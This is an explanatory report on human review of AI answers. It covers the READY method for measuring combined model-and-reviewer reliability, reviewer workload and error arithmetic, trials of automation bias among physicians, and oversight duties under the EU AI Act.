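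## Human review: reviewer error, workload and the READY evaluation

A system that withholds an answer often passes the question to a person, who can also get it wrong. Suppose two hospitals each send 15% of their questions to reviewers, who get 5% of them wrong at the first hospital and 40% wrong at the second. Both systems have the same abstention rate, but the second is much more dangerous.

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for evaluating an AI system together with its reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, published it in September 2026. They calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement as

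R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h.

Here c is coverage, a is the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and a_h is the share of escalated cases that the reviewers get right. If 99% of unreviewed answers are right at both hospitals, R is 98.4% at the first and 93.2% at the second.

An organization using READY sets a target for R and looks for the confidence cut-off that meets it with the least human review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each cut-off on half of their cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of the estimate's margin of error, at 95% confidence, reached the target. Most cut-offs that only just met the target on the first half failed this test, so they aimed 5 percentage points higher. Across all the targets they tried, this raised the share that qualified from 46% to 95%.

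### "Indeterminate" as an answer

One question in the clinical-audit task described in the first section is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the record lacks the necessary blood tests, "indeterminate" is the correct verdict and counts as a success. The tests were missing in 123 of the 750 cases, and another 27 cases were medically ambiguous.

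Escalation depends on the agent's stated confidence. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, an "indeterminate" verdict at 95% confidence needs no review, while a "yes" at 55% goes to a clinician.

Confusing the verdict with the decision to escalate would cause two kinds of error. If a system escalated every "indeterminate" verdict, it would send clinicians many cases in which they could only confirm that the data were missing, but if it escalated none, it would miss cases in which the agent had overlooked a blood test.

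### What the READY experiments found

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems, which were right on 66% to 76% of cases without review. The table shows four of them at a reliability target of 76%, assuming that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Reviewer success rate needed |
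|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower end of its margin of error, 72.5%, was too low.

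No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so the reviewers' 90% success rate is an assumption. If reviewers got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. The rate could also vary with the cut-off, since reviewers have a harder job when a system escalates only its hardest cases.

With reviewers assumed to be right 90% of the time, no system in the evaluation could exceed 90% reliability. At a reliability target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review.

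A target of 76% is very low for medicine. By the formula, about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. The experiment is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't establish that any of them is safe to use.

### A day of 10,000 queries

Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries a day. It answers 8,500 itself and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes 85 errors. It escalates the other 1,500 to reviewers who get 5% wrong, which adds 75 errors. The reviewers handle 15% of the queries but make almost half of the errors. At six minutes a case, the reviews take 150 hours a day, which requires 25 reviewers with six productive hours each.

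If volume doubles and the service hires nobody, the same 25 people have three minutes for each case. The table shows how the total depends on their error rate.

| Queries and staff | Minutes per case | Reviewer error rate | System errors | Reviewer errors | Errors per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 25 reviewers | 6 | 5% | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| 20,000, 50 reviewers | 6 | 5% | 170 | 150 | 160 |
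| 20,000, 25 reviewers | 3 | 10% | 170 | 300 | 235 |
| 20,000, 25 reviewers | 3 | 20% | 170 | 600 | 385 |

The abstention rate is 15% in every row. The higher reviewer error rates are assumptions, and a real service would have to measure its own.

If the 25 reviewers kept taking six minutes a case, they would fall behind by 1,500 cases a day. After five days, 7,500 people would be waiting for an answer.

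Another option is to review only the 1,500 least certain cases, at six minutes each, and release the model's answers to the other 1,500. If reviewers still get 5% wrong, this produces fewer errors than rushing through all 3,000 at a 10% error rate, as long as the model gets less than 15% of the released cases wrong. For questions where an error could cause serious harm, the service may do better to tell some users that it can't answer.

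### Physicians shown wrong advice

A reviewer's error rate also depends on the draft she sees, because automation bias can lead her to accept a wrong answer she would not have given on her own.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

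Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

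An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Its 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also finds that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice.

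Both experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. Rarer errors would give reviewers fewer chances to go wrong but might also make them less alert.

### Trials in which review worked well

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those, or 10%, the pathologist did worse by adopting it. That rate may understate the pathologists' bias toward the AI's predictions, because they might have gotten some of the other 108 wrong without help.

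In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 70 US physicians. On difficult diagnostic cases, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it after giving their own, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's main results and 90% in its abstract, not significantly different from either group that saw its opinion. The trial gives good evidence that the AI helped the physicians, but no evidence that they improved on the AI.

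Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and those who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

### Sending cases to whoever is better at them

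READY's clinical experiment, like most cascades, escalates the cases that the agent is least sure about. Learning-to-defer methods instead compare the model's chance of being right with the reviewer's on the same case. Under the escalation rule in the section on routers, if an error loses 9 points and a review loses 0.1, the system should escalate only when the reviewer is more than one percentage point more likely than the model to be right. If releasing the answer and escalating would both lose points on average, the system should abstain.

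The table applies this to four invented cases at a veterinary service. A rule based only on the model's confidence would escalate every case below 90%.

| Case | Model right | Vet right | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose for a dog with several illnesses | 60% | 95% | escalate | escalate |
| Blurred photo of a tablet | 60% | 50% | escalate | abstain |
| Possible signs of an overdose | 92% | 99% | release | escalate |
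| Standard dose for a healthy dog | 95% | 95% | release | release |

Under the confidence rule, the vet wastes time on the blurred photo and doesn't see the possible overdose. To learn the better rule, the service needs records of how vets and the model performed on the same kinds of cases, including cases where the model was confident.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives an example in which people were often less accurate than an AI. Clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted its recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

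With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so wrong advice doesn't explain most of them. A service would need evidence that these clinicians do better than the AI on the images it is unsure about before sending them such images to review.

Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

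### Sources and accuracy ratings

Chanda and colleagues found that showing reviewers the model's sources can backfire. They asked the physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

A supporting source was still a useful sign overall that an answer was right. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physician raters saw a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. The danger comes from sources that appear to support a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

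The physicians saw the sources together with the AI's answer. A service could instead show the sources first, so that a reviewer reads them before seeing the answer they are meant to support. Chanda and colleagues didn't test this order.

Explanations have a mixed record too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A link to the exact passage in a guideline may therefore help reviewers more than a fluent explanation.

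*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more successful remedy. In a randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgments of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested both additions together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The rating would also fail if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

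### Judging before seeing the draft

A reviewer could also record her own answer before seeing the model's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading.

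When the recommendations were misleading, people who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying the recommendation completely. When the recommendations were sound, judging first made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was slightly unfavorable and the trial was not designed to rule out harm.

Everett and colleagues' results suggest that it may matter whether physicians see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The order made no significant difference to their total scores, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI in that trial was usually right, and the researchers hadn't planted errors in its advice.

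Judging first is therefore most useful where drafts are often wrong. Suppose it stops reviewers from accepting 20 in every 100 wrong drafts but leads them to reject 3 in every 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally serious, judging first reduces errors when more than about 13% of drafts are wrong. Escalated cases could easily exceed that share. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on READY's test half as on the first half, more than half of the verdicts it sent to review were wrong. At the same rates, judging first would cause more errors than it prevented in a routine audit of answers that are 99% right.

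The software also has to keep the two judgments separate. Everett and colleagues found signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned towards the physician's answer if she had pasted it in first. The system should therefore write its draft before the reviewer enters her judgment and keep it hidden until she has finished.

### Planted errors and limits on workload

A service can measure reviewers' vigilance by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. The trials with deliberate errors used the same principle and revealed a weakness that remained after 20 hours of training. They didn't test whether regular checks make reviewers more careful.

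If each of 25 reviewers gets 30 planted errors a month and together they catch 80%, the team's true catch rate is probably between 77% and 83%. Checking the 750 drafts takes 75 hours, or three hours per reviewer. The result for one person is much less certain. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 could have a true rate from about 61% to 92%, so a manager shouldn't discipline her based on one month's figures.

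The service should also plant drafts it knows are correct, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. It has to stop the planted false drafts from reaching users, even when a reviewer approves them.

Limiting workload is a plausible remedy, but none of these trials varied how many cases a reviewer had to handle. Six minutes per review may be too short for difficult cases, since physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took between 10 and 12 minutes per case with AI. At 11 minutes, the 1,500 daily reviews in the example would need 46 people instead of 25.

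A limit of 60 cases a day for each reviewer would preserve the six minutes per case when volume doubled. The service would then have to choose openly whether to hire more reviewers, make people wait or decline more questions.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

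Awareness may not be enough, since physicians with AI training still followed wrong advice. Article 26 of the Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An airline's customer-service chatbot would normally fall outside both groups.

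### Authority and blame

A company can have a reviewer approve every escalated answer without giving her real power over it. On the day when volume doubles, each of the 25 reviewers signs off 120 cases. If a reviewer gets 10% wrong, she signs 12 wrong decisions, compared with 3 on a normal day. Her employer decided how much time she had, but a complaint may well name her. Chatrath and colleagues cite research showing that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

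A reviewer with real authority can overrule the system without a manager's permission, see the original record as well as the model's summary, and hold a case that needs more time. She also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell". If the form offers only "approve" and "reject", she has to guess when she is unsure, just as a model does on an accuracy benchmark.

The service's log can help identify what reviewers lack. If managers often release drafts that reviewers have rejected, the reviewers lack authority. If reviewers approve drafts with planted errors, they more likely lack time, information or skill, and holding them responsible won't give them any of these.
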